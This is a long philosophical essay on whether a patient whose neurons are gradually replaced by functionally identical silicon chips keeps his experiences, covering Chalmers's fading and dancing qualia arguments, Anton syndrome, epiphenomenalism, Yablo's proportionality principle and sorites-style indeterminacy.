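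Block describes a real patient who may come closer. The man considered himself blind and could not tell whether the lights in a room were on. But a small part of his primary visual cortex had survived, and he could read single words and recognize faces in the upper right of his visual field. He denied seeing anything, and when asked how he did it, he said "it clicks". Block tentatively suggests that he had visual access without visual experience. If so, he was right about his own experience. If he did experience the words and faces, he badly underestimated his experience, whereas Joe overestimates his.

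Joe's condition most resembles Anton syndrome, in which people who have become blind insist that they can see. The syndrome is rare and usually results from a stroke that damages the visual areas on both sides of the brain but leaves the eyes intact. Patients may walk into furniture and describe a visitor's clothes wrongly. If someone points out a mistake, they may blame poor light or say that they need their glasses. Block adds that tests can often reveal that patients have some implicit knowledge of their blindness.

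Chalmers accepts that such patients believe they are having visual experiences when they probably have none. But he argues that, because they are not fully rational, they are not counterexamples to his claim. He says that once a person's ability to form beliefs is damaged, "anything goes", and the person might equally believe that he is Napoleon. Joe does not confabulate (invent false explanations without intending to deceive).

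Suppose that the surgeons first replace all the neurons that handle vision, and that this removes Joe's visual experience but leaves his other experiences unchanged. Joe is now blind in that sense, but he hasn't noticed. Something like this actually happens in Anton syndrome, so Mogensen thinks Chalmers needs to explain why it is so much harder to accept in Joe's case.

An identity theorist can add that rationality comes in degrees. Some people with Anton syndrome are generally confused, but others talk sensibly about most subjects and are irrational mainly in what they say about their sight. It seems possible for someone slightly more rational than this second group to still be wrong about whether they can see. If so, Joe may be more rational still, and Chalmers would have to say how rational someone must be before the mistake becomes incredible.

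The trouble with this argument is that a more rational patient would be more likely to discover that he was blind. He would notice that he kept bumping into chairs and that nobody agreed with his descriptions. People with Anton syndrome still believe they can see despite such evidence. Joe has none, because he finds his seat without help and describes the players' uniforms correctly. The patients' strokes have also changed their functional organization, while Joe's is intact, so in that respect they differ in kind.

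Part of this can help the identity theorist. Joe can remain mistaken without ignoring anything, so his mistake need not be irrational. If his experience has faded, his failure to notice may be easier to understand than the failure of patients with Anton syndrome to notice their blindness. But the syndrome gives her no evidence that experience can fade while everything else works normally.

The patients may not even be wrong about their experience. Some may have vivid mental images or hallucinations and mistake these for sight. Their reports of visual experience would then be correct, even though they were not seeing the room.

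Others may have no visual experience and still be convinced that they do. Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, discusses Anton syndrome together with zombies and borrows an idea from theories of perception. Some philosophers hold that seeing a dagger and hallucinating one are very different states, even if the person cannot tell them apart. The same might be true of introspecting an experience and merely seeming to introspect one. An identity theorist could say that Joe only seems to be introspecting a bright red experience. This would describe his mistake but would not make it more likely that someone like him could exist.

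### How much of the gap do these cases close?

These cases show at most that people can be wrong about a faint sound or the edges of their vision, and that brain damage can leave a person wrong about whether he sees at all. This weakens the idea that nobody can be badly mistaken about his own experience. But none of these people is known to combine normal abilities with faded experience, as Joe does. Joe's experience has also faded in all his senses at once, and he has no prospect of finding out.

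In each of these studies, researchers suspected a mismatch between experience and report because of something the person did or failed to do, such as missing a change or bumping into a chair. Someone whose experience had faded while everything else stayed the same would pass all their tests, so they would record that person's experience as normal. The failure to find such a person therefore gives Chalmers little support. But the identity theorist cannot point to one either, so her reason for thinking that Joe's experience would fade has to come from her theory of what experience is.

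## Could experience change back and forth unnoticed at the flip of a switch?

An identity theorist who doesn't want to defend the case of Joe can grant that the silicon brain has some experience, as long as it is of a different kind. Robot might see a red jersey as vividly as the original patient did, but see it as blue.

This position suits a type identity theorist, since on her view a different physical state in the same role could well be a different experience. Block thinks even two people could differ in this way. Pautz and Stoljar illustrate his view in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book about his work, with Jack and Jill, who behave alike and whose brain states track the same colours in the world. But the states are inverted, so the one Jack is in when he looks at something red is the one Jill is in when she looks at something green. Block concludes that their colour experiences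 are inverted too.

The dancing qualia argument is meant to rule out this possibility. If it works, Robot must see the same red as the original patient, and organizational invariance holds in full.

### From red to blue in ten steps

Chalmers supposes, for the sake of argument, that he sees red when he looks at an apple and that his silicon isomorph sees blue. A series of part-silicon systems connects the two, as before, but he now considers only the systems in which chips have replaced 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent, and so on. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to lead from one to the other. So at least two neighbouring systems in the series must have experiences that a single person could tell apart.

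Suppose, for example, that red and blue are at least 100 barely noticeable differences apart. Ten steps have to cover that distance, so at least one step must cover ten or more of those differences. This holds even if the experience passes through green on the way, because a detour makes the total distance longer.

Chalmers takes himself as one of the two neighbours, calls the other Bill, and supposes that Bill sees blue. The only physical difference between them is that Bill has chips in a small region where Chalmers has neurons. A surgeon copies Bill's chip circuit and installs it in Chalmers's head as a backup. The backup and Chalmers's own neural circuit always receive the same inputs, so their states continue to match, but a switch determines which of them affects the rest of the brain.

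At first Chalmers's neural circuit is in use. The backup has no effect on his processing, so presumably he still sees red. Then the surgeon flips the switch and the chips take over. Chalmers is now the same kind of system as Bill, apart from some disconnected neural tissue that the surgeon could destroy. Since Bill sees blue, Chalmers now sees blue as well. If the surgeon keeps flipping the switch, Chalmers's experience alternates between red and blue.

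Yet he notices nothing. The chips affect the rest of his brain as the neurons would have done, so he doesn't jump, lose his train of thought or say that the apple looks odd. Even if judging involves more than functioning in a certain way, Chalmers thinks it extremely implausible that swapping a circuit for a functional duplicate could produce the new thought "My qualia just flipped". He finds it far more likely that a rational person who is paying full attention can notice a large change in his own experience. In that case, the colours never alternated, and the isomorph sees red too.

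The argument also applies to an identity theorist who thinks that chips dim or abolish experience. The subject's experience would then alternate between vivid and tepid. In 1995 Chalmers thought this much harder to accept than the case of Joe, because the subject misses a sudden and striking change. Mogensen points out that gaps in consciousness could go unnoticed because nobody would be there to register them, but here the subject is conscious throughout, so such gaps can't explain the failure to notice.

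Chalmers adds that surgeons could in principle perform the experiment on him. He would report a constant shade of red and become even more convinced that functional organization determines experience. He admits that this would not be proof, though he thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute. But his report would not be evidence, because it follows from the design of the switch, and an identity theorist who believes that the colours alternate predicts the same report.

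### Why full attention might not help

In his 2010 reply, Schwitzgebel pictures introspection as a module near the front of the brain, which would miss any change in the visual cortex that did not alter the signals reaching the module. He compares the subject to a brain in a vat, which cannot use its senses to detect its situation because someone has arranged for it to receive the normal signals. He admits his model of introspection is too simple but thinks it conveys the idea.

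Noticing a change would presumably also require comparing the present with a moment ago. Suppose the neural circuit sends forward a pattern of signals, P, while Chalmers sees red, and another part of his brain records it. After the flip, the chips send P while he sees blue. His brain compares P with the record of P and finds no difference. Staring harder at the apple does not help, because the chips respond to signals from the front of the brain just as the neurons would.

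Full attention could therefore reveal the change only if it gave the subject access to his experience by some route that bypassed these signals. Chalmers describes no such route, and it is hard to see how he could, because he agrees that nothing in the subject's functioning changes. He could still answer that describing how the subject might miss the change doesn't make it likely that he would. Chalmers is asking how closely experience and thought are connected in our world, and describing a possible wiring that separates them doesn't answer that question. But the description does show that the subject could miss the change without being inattentive or irrational.

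In *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia*, Hawthorne imagines telling Fred and Twin Fred that the right side of their visual experience will suddenly change three or four times in the next five minutes, at unannounced times. Fred has been lied to and sees red the whole time. Twin Fred's experience does switch between red and blue on the right, but he cannot say when, even though he has been warned and is as alert as anyone could be. After four minutes, each compares the two sides and hesitantly judges that they are the same colour. Fred is correct, but Twin Fred is mistaken, because he has red on the left and blue on the right.

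An identity theorist can dismiss Twin Fred as impossible because he is an exact physical duplicate of Fred. Hawthorne also doubts that such a case is possible, but he was arguing against some philosophers who think that physical facts do not guarantee any particular experience. The identity theorist can't as easily dismiss a case in which a surgeon installs a backup only for the circuits that handle the right side of vision. The theorist would then have to say that a man who experiences two very different colours side by side, and who knows about the switch, sincerely calls them the same. The comparison model still explains his mistake, because the signals from the two sides match, but many people will find this version the hardest of all to believe.

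Real people miss large changes in what they see, a phenomenon known as change blindness. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a different person replaces the one you are talking to during a brief interruption, and you carry on without noticing. You were attending to the person, so attention to an object doesn't guarantee that you will notice when it changes. Schwitzgebel accepts that such failures may be less severe than missing a flip of the switch, and that it can be hard to say exactly what someone was attending to. For example, you might attend to a man's question but not to his face.

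A commenter on his blog post raised a more serious difference. People could have noticed the changes they miss in change blindness, whereas the man with the switch could not notice the change however hard he tried. Schwitzgebel answered that this is unsurprising, since the thought experiment is set up to hide a change that we would ordinarily detect. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on the design of the switch, not on change blindness. The analogy also assumes that people experience the details they miss. If you experienced little of the first man's face, little of your experience changed when the second man appeared.

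Chalmers concedes that his argument leaves open whether colours could invert at the unattended edges of vision. He finds that possibility unappealing because an inverted colour would presumably have to change back whenever the person attended to it. The identity theorist avoids this oddity because she holds that the colour depends on the chips whether or not anyone attends to it.

He also concedes that the argument does not exclude very small inversions. There might be nine shades between dark red and a slightly darker red, each indistinguishable from the next, so the subject would miss each step, as anyone would. Hawthorne suggests that something like this may happen when two colour chips give us slightly different experiences and we judge them to be exactly the same. If so, attentive people do misjudge whether their experiences match, though only when the difference is very small.

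### A change of experience or an experience of change?

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let’s Dance!*, agree that it would be very implausible for one person to miss such a change. They object that Chalmers has not shown that anyone in his story misses one.

Van Heuveln and colleagues call their subject Bob and give him a silicon copy of his visual cortex. They call his body and brain "CarboBob" when the original cortex is connected and "SiliBob" when the silicon one is. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob sees a blue one. When someone flips the switch, a blue experience follows a red one, which is a change of experience. But Chalmers needs an experience of change, and they accuse him of treating the two as the same. Similarly, if the day guard sees a red light and the night guard sees a blue one, the colour is different, but neither guard has seen it change.

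They think his wording encourages the mistake. When he says that the colours change before his eyes, he assumes a single viewer. In another paper, he wrote of a system's "inner eye". That phrase suggests that the rest of the brain watches whatever picture the connected cortex supplies, when the cortex is part of what does the seeing.

Van Heuveln and colleagues mention the possibility that the switch instead alternates between two people, but they do not rely on it. They think it equally reasonable to identify a person by his physical make-up or by his functional organization, so choosing either would beg the question. They argue only that the newly connected system does not experience any change.

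Much of their case concerns memory. They suggest that remembering a colour uses some of the same mechanisms as seeing it. When the silicon cortex is connected, Bob uses it both to see the apple and to remember how it looked a moment ago. He therefore remembers the apple as blue, and as far as he can tell it has been blue all along.

Van Heuveln and colleagues also imagine a switch that instantly replaces Bob's whole brain with a silicon copy and destroys the old one. The copy would be in the same physical state even if no carbon brain had come before it. Its experiences depend on its physical state, so they would be the same too. They therefore could not include an experience of changing from red to blue. Van Heuveln and colleagues think the same reasoning applies when the switch affects only the visual cortex.

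Chalmers had already considered the worry about two people. He says one might reasonably think that switching half the brain created a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. So he limits the replacement to about a tenth of the brain, though he would perhaps allow 20 or 25 per cent. He adds that colour experience may depend mostly on a small area of the visual cortex, in which case a small replacement could turn red into blue all at once. It would be strange if replacing so little of Bob's brain created a new person. But the argument about memory works even if Bob is the same person throughout.

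If Van Heuveln and colleagues are right about memory, their reply helps the identity theorist. Bob would be mistaken about what his experience was like before the flip, not about how vivid or detailed it is now, and attending to the apple now would not correct a false memory.

The reply helps her only if she thinks that chips produce experiences as rich as neurons do. If they produce fainter ones, SiliBob will both remember and see a faint colour but still call it vivid, which is Joe's mistake. The reply also fails when the surgeon installs a backup for only one side of Bob's vision, because he can then compare the two colours without relying on memory. To explain why he calls them the same, she has to return to Schwitzgebel's point about the signals.

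Mogensen reports that by 2010, in *The Character of Consciousness*, Chalmers had changed his mind and considered the fading qualia argument the stronger of the two. The objections from memory and change blindness support this later view. In the fading qualia argument, Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now, and forgetting something or failing to notice a change would not explain that error.

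### What the switch cannot test

The switch works only if the two circuits can take each other's place in one brain. A chip circuit that ran a thousand times faster than the surrounding neurons could not replace a neural one. Chalmers answers that one could test a slowed-down version. The only remaining possibility would then be that a change of speed inverts experience when no other change does, which he finds arbitrary.

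An identity theorist might deny that a system running much faster than a brain would have the same experiences. If a visual experience were an oscillation at 40 cycles per second, for instance, a system running a thousand times faster would oscillate at 40,000 cycles per second, which could be a different kind of physical state. But this would protect her view only for isomorphs that run faster or slower than a brain, and Bob's chips run at the normal speed.

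The switch also cannot change the subject's past, so the argument does not rule out that a person born in the Southern Hemisphere sees green where a physical twin born in the Northern Hemisphere sees red. Chalmers considers this implausible because a distant event would have to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the person's body or surroundings.

Tye argued in 2019 that history does matter to experience, though his examples were different. Block had imagined a person whose body gradually comes to consist of tiny alien-piloted spacecraft that behave exactly like elementary particles. Tye thinks this person would stay conscious, and so would someone whose neurons surgeons replaced one by one with equivalent chips. But he is confident that a system made up of a billion people controlling an artificial body by radio would have no experience. He infers that function cannot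 be all that matters, and that these systems differ in experience because of their histories.

Someone who holds a view like this can agree that experiences never change back and forth unnoticed and still reject organizational invariance. But the view is not much use to a type identity theorist. Tye thinks that headaches survive in the chip brain. And if two brains in the same physical state could have different experiences because of their pasts, an experience could not be a kind of present brain state.

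Block replied that the billion people lack experience because they lack the biological mechanisms that underlie it, so there is no need to bring in history. He complained that Tye appeals to plausibility at every crucial point, and counted ten uses of the word and its variants. To counter the idea that beliefs about experience cannot be massively wrong, he also cited people who are paralysed on one side and deny it. These patients resemble those with Anton syndrome and differ from Joe in the same ways.

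Block's explanation seems to imply that the patient with a chip brain feels nothing either. But according to Pautz and Stoljar, he is much less certain about an android with a silicon brain than about the billion people. He has written that we have no idea what would give us good reason to believe that the android is conscious or that it isn't, and he recognizes that this fits awkwardly with his biological theory.

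### Could our own experiences be dancing?

Chalmers draws a more worrying conclusion from the switch. If experience depends on properties that make no difference to function, the colours we experience may be changing all the time. The molecules in our brains constantly move, change and are replaced. We would expect evolution to keep the brain's functions fairly stable, but he sees no reason why it should do the same for those other properties. Anyone who accepts that the man with the switch notices nothing can no longer rule out such changes in our own experience by assuming that we would notice them.

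The identity theorist can answer that a physical change need not change what kind of state something is in. A glass of water remains water when some of its molecules evaporate and others condense, because water is H2O and not a particular collection of molecules. Likewise, the brain process identical to seeing red may remain the same kind of process after its cells exchange some of their molecules. Polger's version of the theory already allows for this.

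Chalmers says that the only principled place to draw a line is at functional organization, and that a change from neurons to silicon is no more significant in itself than a change from one arrangement of molecules to another. But an identity theorist can draw the line at the boundary of the neural kind, wherever neuroscientists find it. If seeing red is a process in living cells, it survives the replacement of the cells' molecules but not the replacement of the cells with chips.

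She then needs a neural kind broad enough to include the ordinary changes in a person's brain and narrow enough to exclude the chips. If she defines it by fine chemical details, those details may vary from moment to moment, and Chalmers's worry returns. If she defines it by a general pattern of activity, the chips may share it. There seem to be plenty of possible definitions between these extremes, since a neuron today resembles the same neuron yesterday far more closely than it resembles a chip. But she can't confirm by introspection that her colour experiences have stayed the same, because if the neural kind changed while the signals stayed the same, she would be no more likely to notice than the man with the switch. Her evidence that the kind is stable has to come from physiology.

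## If losing experience changes no behaviour, does experience do anything?

Before the operation, the patient complains of a headache, and the headache seems to be why he complains. Afterwards, according to an identity theorist who thinks only neural tissue can have experiences, he has no headache but complains in exactly the same words. If he says the same thing with or without the pain, perhaps the pain never affected what he said.

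Epiphenomenalism is the view that physical events cause experience but experience causes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two nineteenth-century comparisons. T. H. Huxley, who held the view, compared mental events to the whistle on a steam engine, which does nothing to pull the train. William James, who rejected the view, said it made mental events like a traveller's shadow, which has no effect on the traveller's steps.

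An identity theorist should be unhappy to conclude that experience does nothing. Identifying a headache with a brain process is attractive partly because brain processes certainly move lips and hands. She could avoid the conclusion by arguing that the chips would change the patient's behaviour. But if she grants that they would not, and accepts that Joe is wrong about his own experience, she has to explain how a headache can matter to a complaint he would have made without it.

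### The heart and the pump

The philosopher Grover Maxwell, another of the 1980 commentators on Searle, drew the distinction she needs. He described a brain as a network of events joined by causal links. On the identity theory, some events in the network are mental events, such as pains. On epiphenomenalism, mental events dangle from the network, caused by the brain but having no effect on it. Maxwell thought epiphenomenalism could have been true but obviously wasn't.

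If the headache is a process in the network, removing it without a substitute would change what happens next, and the patient might stop complaining. The surgeon needs chips because the neurons had effects that something must reproduce. If the headache were instead a by-product of the network with no effects of its own, the surgeon could remove it, put nothing in its place, and the patient would go on complaining.

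A mechanical pump can keep a patient's blood moving after a surgeon removes the heart, but nobody concludes from this that the heart did nothing. The pump has taken over the heart's work, just as the chips now cause the complaint that the headache used to cause. To find out whether a part does anything, we should compare a patient who has it with one who has neither the part nor a replacement.

Flanagan and Polger (1995), in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, defended conscious inessentialism, the claim that any intelligent activity could in principle be done without consciousness, even if we do it consciously. They denied that this makes consciousness inessential to creatures like us. Computers can learn without awareness, so we might have worked that way too, but it doesn't follow that we do. They suspected that consciousness helps human beings learn and influences their behaviour.

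Daniel Dennett attacked their article in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (1995). In reply, Polger (2000), in *Zombies explained*, argued that a theory can allow for functional duplicates of us that lack consciousness without implying epiphenomenalism. He traced Dennett's argument to a common mistake in reasoning about functions. For example, the fact that a substitute could replace a heart doesn't mean that the original heart did nothing.

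Polger called these duplicates zombies, but Robot is not the kind of zombie that matters most to physicalists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many physicalists accept that merely functional duplicates of us might lack qualia. A counterexample to physicalism would have to be like us in every physical respect. It would have all the physical causes of our complaints but no pain, so pain would seem to add nothing to those causes. Robot, by contrast, lacks the physical process that the identity theorist calls pain. Papineau, Hill and McLaughlin also identify experiences with physical states, so they can give the same reply as Polger.

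The comparison with the heart has a drawback for the identity theorist, because an artificial heart really does pump blood. Flanagan and Polger themselves mention artificial hearts and kidneys to suggest that an artificial brain might do the same things as a real one, and that it would be chauvinistic to demand a nervous system like ours. A functionalist can say that hurting is like pumping, so anything that does the job of pain is really in pain. The identity theorist has to say that a headache is like the heart itself, a particular kind of organ, and not like its pumping. The comparison shows that a replaceable thing can have effects, but it doesn't settle whether a headache is more like the heart or the pumping.

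### Did evolution need pain to hurt?

Something can have effects without having evolved because of them. A doctor who hears a heartbeat may order a test, but hearts did not evolve to be heard. In *Consciousness, adaptation and epiphenomenalism* (2002), Polger and Flanagan conclude that if some kinds of consciousness, such as dreams, are not adaptations, this threatens the causal power of consciousness less than people have supposed.

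In their 1995 article, they also reported searching widely for a credible explanation of why consciousness evolved without finding one. One proposal was that the brain computes many things at once and uses consciousness to give its control centre only the most important information. They answered that this explains why the centre receives a selection, but not why the selected information is conscious. They raised a similar doubt about lust. Male luna moths fly miles to find a mate by following chemicals in the air, and detecting the chemicals unconsciously would seem to guide them just as well.

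An identity theorist can still explain why pain evolved. Natural selection acted on animals with nerve cells, not silicon chips. If pain is a process in nerve cells that kept animals away from injury, then pain helped those animals survive. The hurting did not have to bring a separate benefit, because it is that same process. Other processes could have protected the animals too, but pain would still have done so, just as hearts pump blood even though a mechanical pump could do the same.

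### Which property produced the complaint?

The objector can now accept that the headache caused the complaint, and ask which of the headache's properties mattered. A red brick breaks a window because it is heavy and moving fast, not because it is red. *Is There A Problem* states the general assumption that one event causes another in virtue of some of its properties, and that most of its properties are irrelevant. Perhaps the fact that the headache is neural is likewise irrelevant to its causing the complaint.

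The philosopher Stephen Yablo developed a principle that makes this worry precise. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) retells his example of Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo says it is better to cite the target's redness as the cause than its scarlet colour, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red. He also makes the stronger claim that the redness caused the peck and the scarlet colour did not.

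Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, states the test more exactly. If x and y are possible causes of an effect e, then

x screens off y from e if e would still have occurred had x occurred without y.

Red screens off scarlet, because a crimson target would also have made Sophie peck. Yablo treats red as a part of scarlet, because scarlet is a more specific shade of red. Under his principle of proportionality, a cause should include enough to produce its effect and nothing extra. No part of a cause may screen off the whole cause, and the cause must screen off anything that contains it as a part.

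Yablo meant this to defend the claim that mental states cause behaviour against the objection that neural states cause it instead. When a man in pain winces, Yablo says, the pain is better proportioned to the wince than his neural state is, to the extent that he would still have winced if a different neural state had realized the same pain. This defence relies on multiple realizability, so a type identity theorist cannot use it. Yablo says that identifying mental states with physical ones "runs away from" the traditional problem of how mental states distinct from physical states could influence them. The type identity theorist may not mind, since she thinks the states are not distinct and so the problem doesn't arise for her.

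His principle raises a different problem for her. Let N be the neural state that she identifies with the headache, C the chip state that replaces it, and R the report "My head hurts". Let F be the state of having something in one's head that does N's job, taking in the same signals and sending the same signals on. The patient has N before the operation and C after it, so both times he has F and makes report R. If the surgeon had removed the neurons and installed nothing, the patient would have had neither N nor C, and therefore not F, and would not have made the report.

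If F had occurred without N, R would still have occurred, because that is what happens after the operation. So F screens off N from R. If F also counts as a part of N, then N fails Yablo's test and F is the better candidate for the cause. A functionalist says that the headache is F, but the identity theorist says that it is N, so on her view having a headache did not make the patient say that he had one.

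### Must a cause be proportional to its effect?

This argument requires the stronger of Yablo's claims about Sophie. If redness is only preferable to scarlet as a cause, N might cause R even though F explains R better.

The stronger claim has odd consequences. Suppose a man winces at any headache worse than a mild one, and today he has a throbbing headache and winces. A moderate headache would have been enough, so the stronger claim implies that the throbbing headache did not make him wince. It seems more natural to say that it did, and that we have described it in more detail than we needed. *Determining the mental to physical relationship* takes Yablo to argue that redness and scarlet do not compete to be the cause, so there is a sense in which Sophie pecks because the target is red and also because it is scarlet. If N and F are related in this way, the identity theorist can say that both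 caused R.

Mental and physical properties may not be related as red is to scarlet, and *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that they are not. For example, different shades of a colour exclude each other, so no patch can be both scarlet and crimson all over. N and C do not seem to exclude each other, because the subject of the dancing qualia argument has a neural circuit and its silicon double in matching states at the same time.

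Another difference is that a scarlet thing is always red, but N might occur without F. If N is a pattern of firing in certain cells, those cells could fire in the same way in a dish, connected to nothing, without performing any of their usual functions. In that case F is not a part of N, and Yablo's principle doesn't disqualify N as a cause.

The objector could demand that a cause survive comparison with every rival, whether or not the rival is a part of it. Yablo calls this requirement superproportionality and rejects it as far too strict. He shows this with a rough calculation. Suppose that each possible cause has an even chance of screening off any other. To survive a rival, a candidate must screen it off and must not be screened off in return, and the chance of both is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. The candidate therefore fails with a probability of 3/4. With two candidates, the probability that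 both fail is 3/4 × 3/4, or about 56 per cent. With n candidates, Yablo puts the probability that none survives at

(1 − (1/4)^(n−1))^n,

which comes to about 98 per cent when n is 5. The even chances are only an assumption, but they illustrate how easily the requirement could leave ordinary effects without any cause.

The objector can use the pattern of timing and strength in the cells' firing instead of F, and cells have that pattern even in a dish. If C repeats the pattern, then the pattern is a better candidate than F for a part of N, and it screens N off in the same way. The reply based on cells in a dish therefore works only if the objector chooses a property that N could lack.

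Peter Menzies, in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, doubts that Yablo's observations have the force Yablo claimed for them. He turns instead to contrastive causation, the idea that a cause makes a difference relative to some alternative. Applied to this case, the idea implies that the patient complains because he has N rather than no activity at all, but that having N rather than C makes no difference to what he says. So the headache does have effects, as the identity theorist claimed, but its being neural rather than silicon explains nothing about the complaint.

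Functionalists have a similar problem. *Is There A Problem* discusses an argument that mental properties, as functionalists define them, are causally irrelevant. Suppose that a pill puts someone to sleep. Its chemistry seems to cause the sleep, and it sounds empty to add that the pill also worked by having some property or other that puts people to sleep. If pain is the property of having some state or other that makes people complain, pain may likewise fail to explain why they complain. The functionalist can define the functional property F by signals inside the brain, which makes the explanation less empty, but the neural property N may still seem to be what causes those signals.

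*Causal-Pattern Theories of Consciousness* raises a related difficulty for three leading scientific theories: global workspace theory, integrated information theory, and a theory on which a state is conscious because of its relation to a higher-order thought about it. Each requires a conscious process to have a particular causal pattern. But the process could have the same effects on the rest of the organism without that pattern, so its being conscious seems unnecessary to explain those effects. The identity theorist can fairly say that she shares this problem with most of her rivals.

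### Is "I am in pain" evidence of pain?

If the patient would say he was in pain whether or not he was, it may seem that neither he nor anyone else should believe his report.

This is close to what Chalmers called the paradox of phenomenal judgment, the subject of a chapter in *The Conscious Mind*. A phenomenal judgment is a judgment about one's own experience, such as "I am in pain". Chalmers thought a physical account of the brain could in principle explain why he makes such judgments, but could not explain experience itself. Experience therefore seems to play no part in explaining why he says he has it.

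Yetter-Chappell (2016), in *There is No Paradox of Phenomenal Judgment*, presents the puzzle with a zombie twin who scratches at her leg and whose brain activity is the same as her conscious counterpart's. The twin presumably judges, wrongly, that she has an itch. Yetter-Chappell argues that there is no real paradox, even for an epiphenomenalist. The paradox seems to arise only when someone is a dualist about qualia but still thinks of the subject and her thoughts as purely physical.

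The identity theorist replies that no such twin is possible, because anyone whose brain is in the same state has the same itch. In an ordinary person, the itch causes the judgment, so an explanation of the judgment has to include the itch. For the identity theorist, the puzzle concerns only people whose neurons have been replaced by chips, whereas for Chalmers it concerns everyone, because he thinks physical causes are enough to explain each person's judgments.

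That still leaves the question of whether our own reports are good evidence. *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* discusses a similar question about illusionism, the view that experience only seems to exist. It concludes that the most defensible illusionist argument counts at most against our justification for believing in experience, not against its reality. Similarly, Robot's saying "I am in pain" when he isn't may show that your saying it is weaker evidence than you thought, but it does not show that you are not in pain when you say it.

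The more Robots there are, the weaker the reports are as evidence of experience. Suppose that in a town of 1,000, only the 100 people with headaches report having one. Every report is true. If 100 silicon patients then move in and report headaches without feeling anything, only half the reports are true, and a doctor who can't tell the two groups apart should trust each report much less. Nobody has actually had the operation, so the possibility of a Robot doesn't make the reports of the people we know less reliable.

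The identity theorist can say that your belief that you have a headache is well grounded because your pain caused it, even though a chip could have caused the same belief. Suppose you see a cup of tea on the table and believe that it is there. A perfect hologram would have given you the same belief, but yours still seems well grounded because the tea caused it in the normal way.

This account of knowledge is respectable, though not universally accepted, and it is harder to accept about pain than about tea, because we expect to be wrong about tea now and then. A person with a headache doesn't usually think of it as the probable cause of his complaint. Papineau reports Chalmers's view that we do not think of phenomenal states in terms of functional roles at all. If that is right, the person does not just mean "whatever is making me say this" by "pain", and he takes himself to know something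 about how his head feels. The identity theorist can agree that he knows it, but she has to add that he would have made the same judgment if a chip had replaced the feeling.

Functionalists do not have to add anything like this. They think the physical mechanism by which a brain learns that it is conscious is itself the experience of perceiving oneself as conscious, as Reducing Suffering's *What Knowledge of Consciousness Says about Theories of Consciousness* explains. A chip that took over the mechanism would also take over the experience, so the brain's judgment that it is conscious would still be true.

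### People who never had neurons

Robot learned the word "pain" from headaches and grazed knees when he still had neurons. An identity theorist can therefore say that real pain caused him to acquire the word and that the chips only keep him using it. She cannot say this about people who were made of silicon from the start.

The philosopher Todd Moody imagined a planet whose people behave very much as we do but are not conscious. He argued that such people could learn to talk fluently about dreams and feelings if they grew up among us, but could never have invented such talk themselves. Flanagan and Polger replied that inventing it was unlikely but not impossible. In their example, the planet's people notice that they bump into trees when their light receptors point the wrong way, and come to call pointing them the right way "seeing". At night, while these people recharge, their speech centres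 stay active and produce odd stories, which they repeat in the morning and call "dreams". Their philosophers wonder whether other people are conscious, and all of them call themselves conscious.

If the planet's people are silicon isomorphs of us, Moody's doubt no longer helps, because we have stipulated that they say everything we say. A chip state, C, causes them to say "pain", while a neural state, N, causes us to say it. The identity theorist can suggest that their word refers to C and ours to N. Humans were in N when they learned to say "pain", so our reports can be about a neural state even if the speaker, like Smart's peasant, has never heard of neurons.

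But whenever someone learned the word from a headache, both N and F were present. Chemists could justify identifying water with H2O because its composition explains why it boils and freezes as it does. N could similarly explain why people with headaches wince and complain, but F would explain the same behaviour, and would still do so after the operation. The way people learned the word therefore does not settle whether they were talking about a kind of neural state or about anything with the same function.

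It is also hard to see how our reports could favour our side over theirs. An identity theorist who thinks that all experience is neural says that we have experiences and they do not. She might be right, but a philosopher on the silicon planet would be equally confident of the reverse, and could defend it with the same theory by exchanging N and C.

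## Must experience either fade or vanish at a single step?

If Robot feels nothing, Chalmers argued, the patient's experience must either have faded as chips replaced the neurons or have vanished at a single replacement. Both possibilities assume that at every stage there is a definite fact about what the patient experiences. Many gradual changes have stages with no such fact. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time is at some stage neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and no single hair makes the difference. An identity theorist can suggest that neuron replacement is similar, and that at some stages there is no definite fact about what the patient experiences.

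### Heaps of sand

The sorites paradox is named after the Greek word for heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap. If both claims are true, someone who removes the grains one at a time will still have a heap when only one grain remains. The second claim must be wrong, but denying it seems to imply that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap.

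One could argue for silicon consciousness in the same way. The patient is conscious at the start, replacing one neuron never makes a conscious system unconscious, and so Robot is conscious. This argument would be as weak as the one about the heap. Cuda came close to making it when he challenged physicalists to say which Fred was the first to differ mentally from his intact counterpart.

Chalmers denies that his argument is a sorites. He accepts that there may be a continuum between rich experience and none, but he rejects the cases in the middle because someone like Joe would be hopelessly wrong about his own experience. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers does not need to claim that one neuron never makes a difference. A single replacement could end an experience that had already faded almost to nothing.

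Chalmers fills the middle of the series with weaker experiences, such as tepid pink. But the middle of a sorites series contains ordinary piles of sand that are neither definitely heaps nor definitely not heaps, rather than faint heaps.

### The bronze Aristotle

Mogensen supposes that the patient's vivid experience of the basketball game is a pattern of activity spanning the whole brain, and that any different experience would be a different pattern. He takes this idea from Dehaene, who describes synchronized activity that binds distant groups of neurons. Dehaene thinks a computer simulation could be conscious, but Mogensen adds the requirement that the pattern consist of brain activity, much as water has to be H2O and not just any drinkable, transparent liquid.

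During the operation the pattern stays the same, because the chips send the same signals as the neurons did. Only the material changes, so it becomes less and less clear that the pattern still counts as brain activity. Presumably nobody could say exactly how much of the active matter has to be neural. When the patient has few chips, he definitely has his original experience. Later it is indeterminate whether he has it, and near the end he definitely lacks it. He never has a different experience, because the pattern never changes.

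Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle. Aristotle's admirers gradually replace tiny parts of it with gold, keeping its shape exactly the same. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is definitely no bronze of any other philosopher there.

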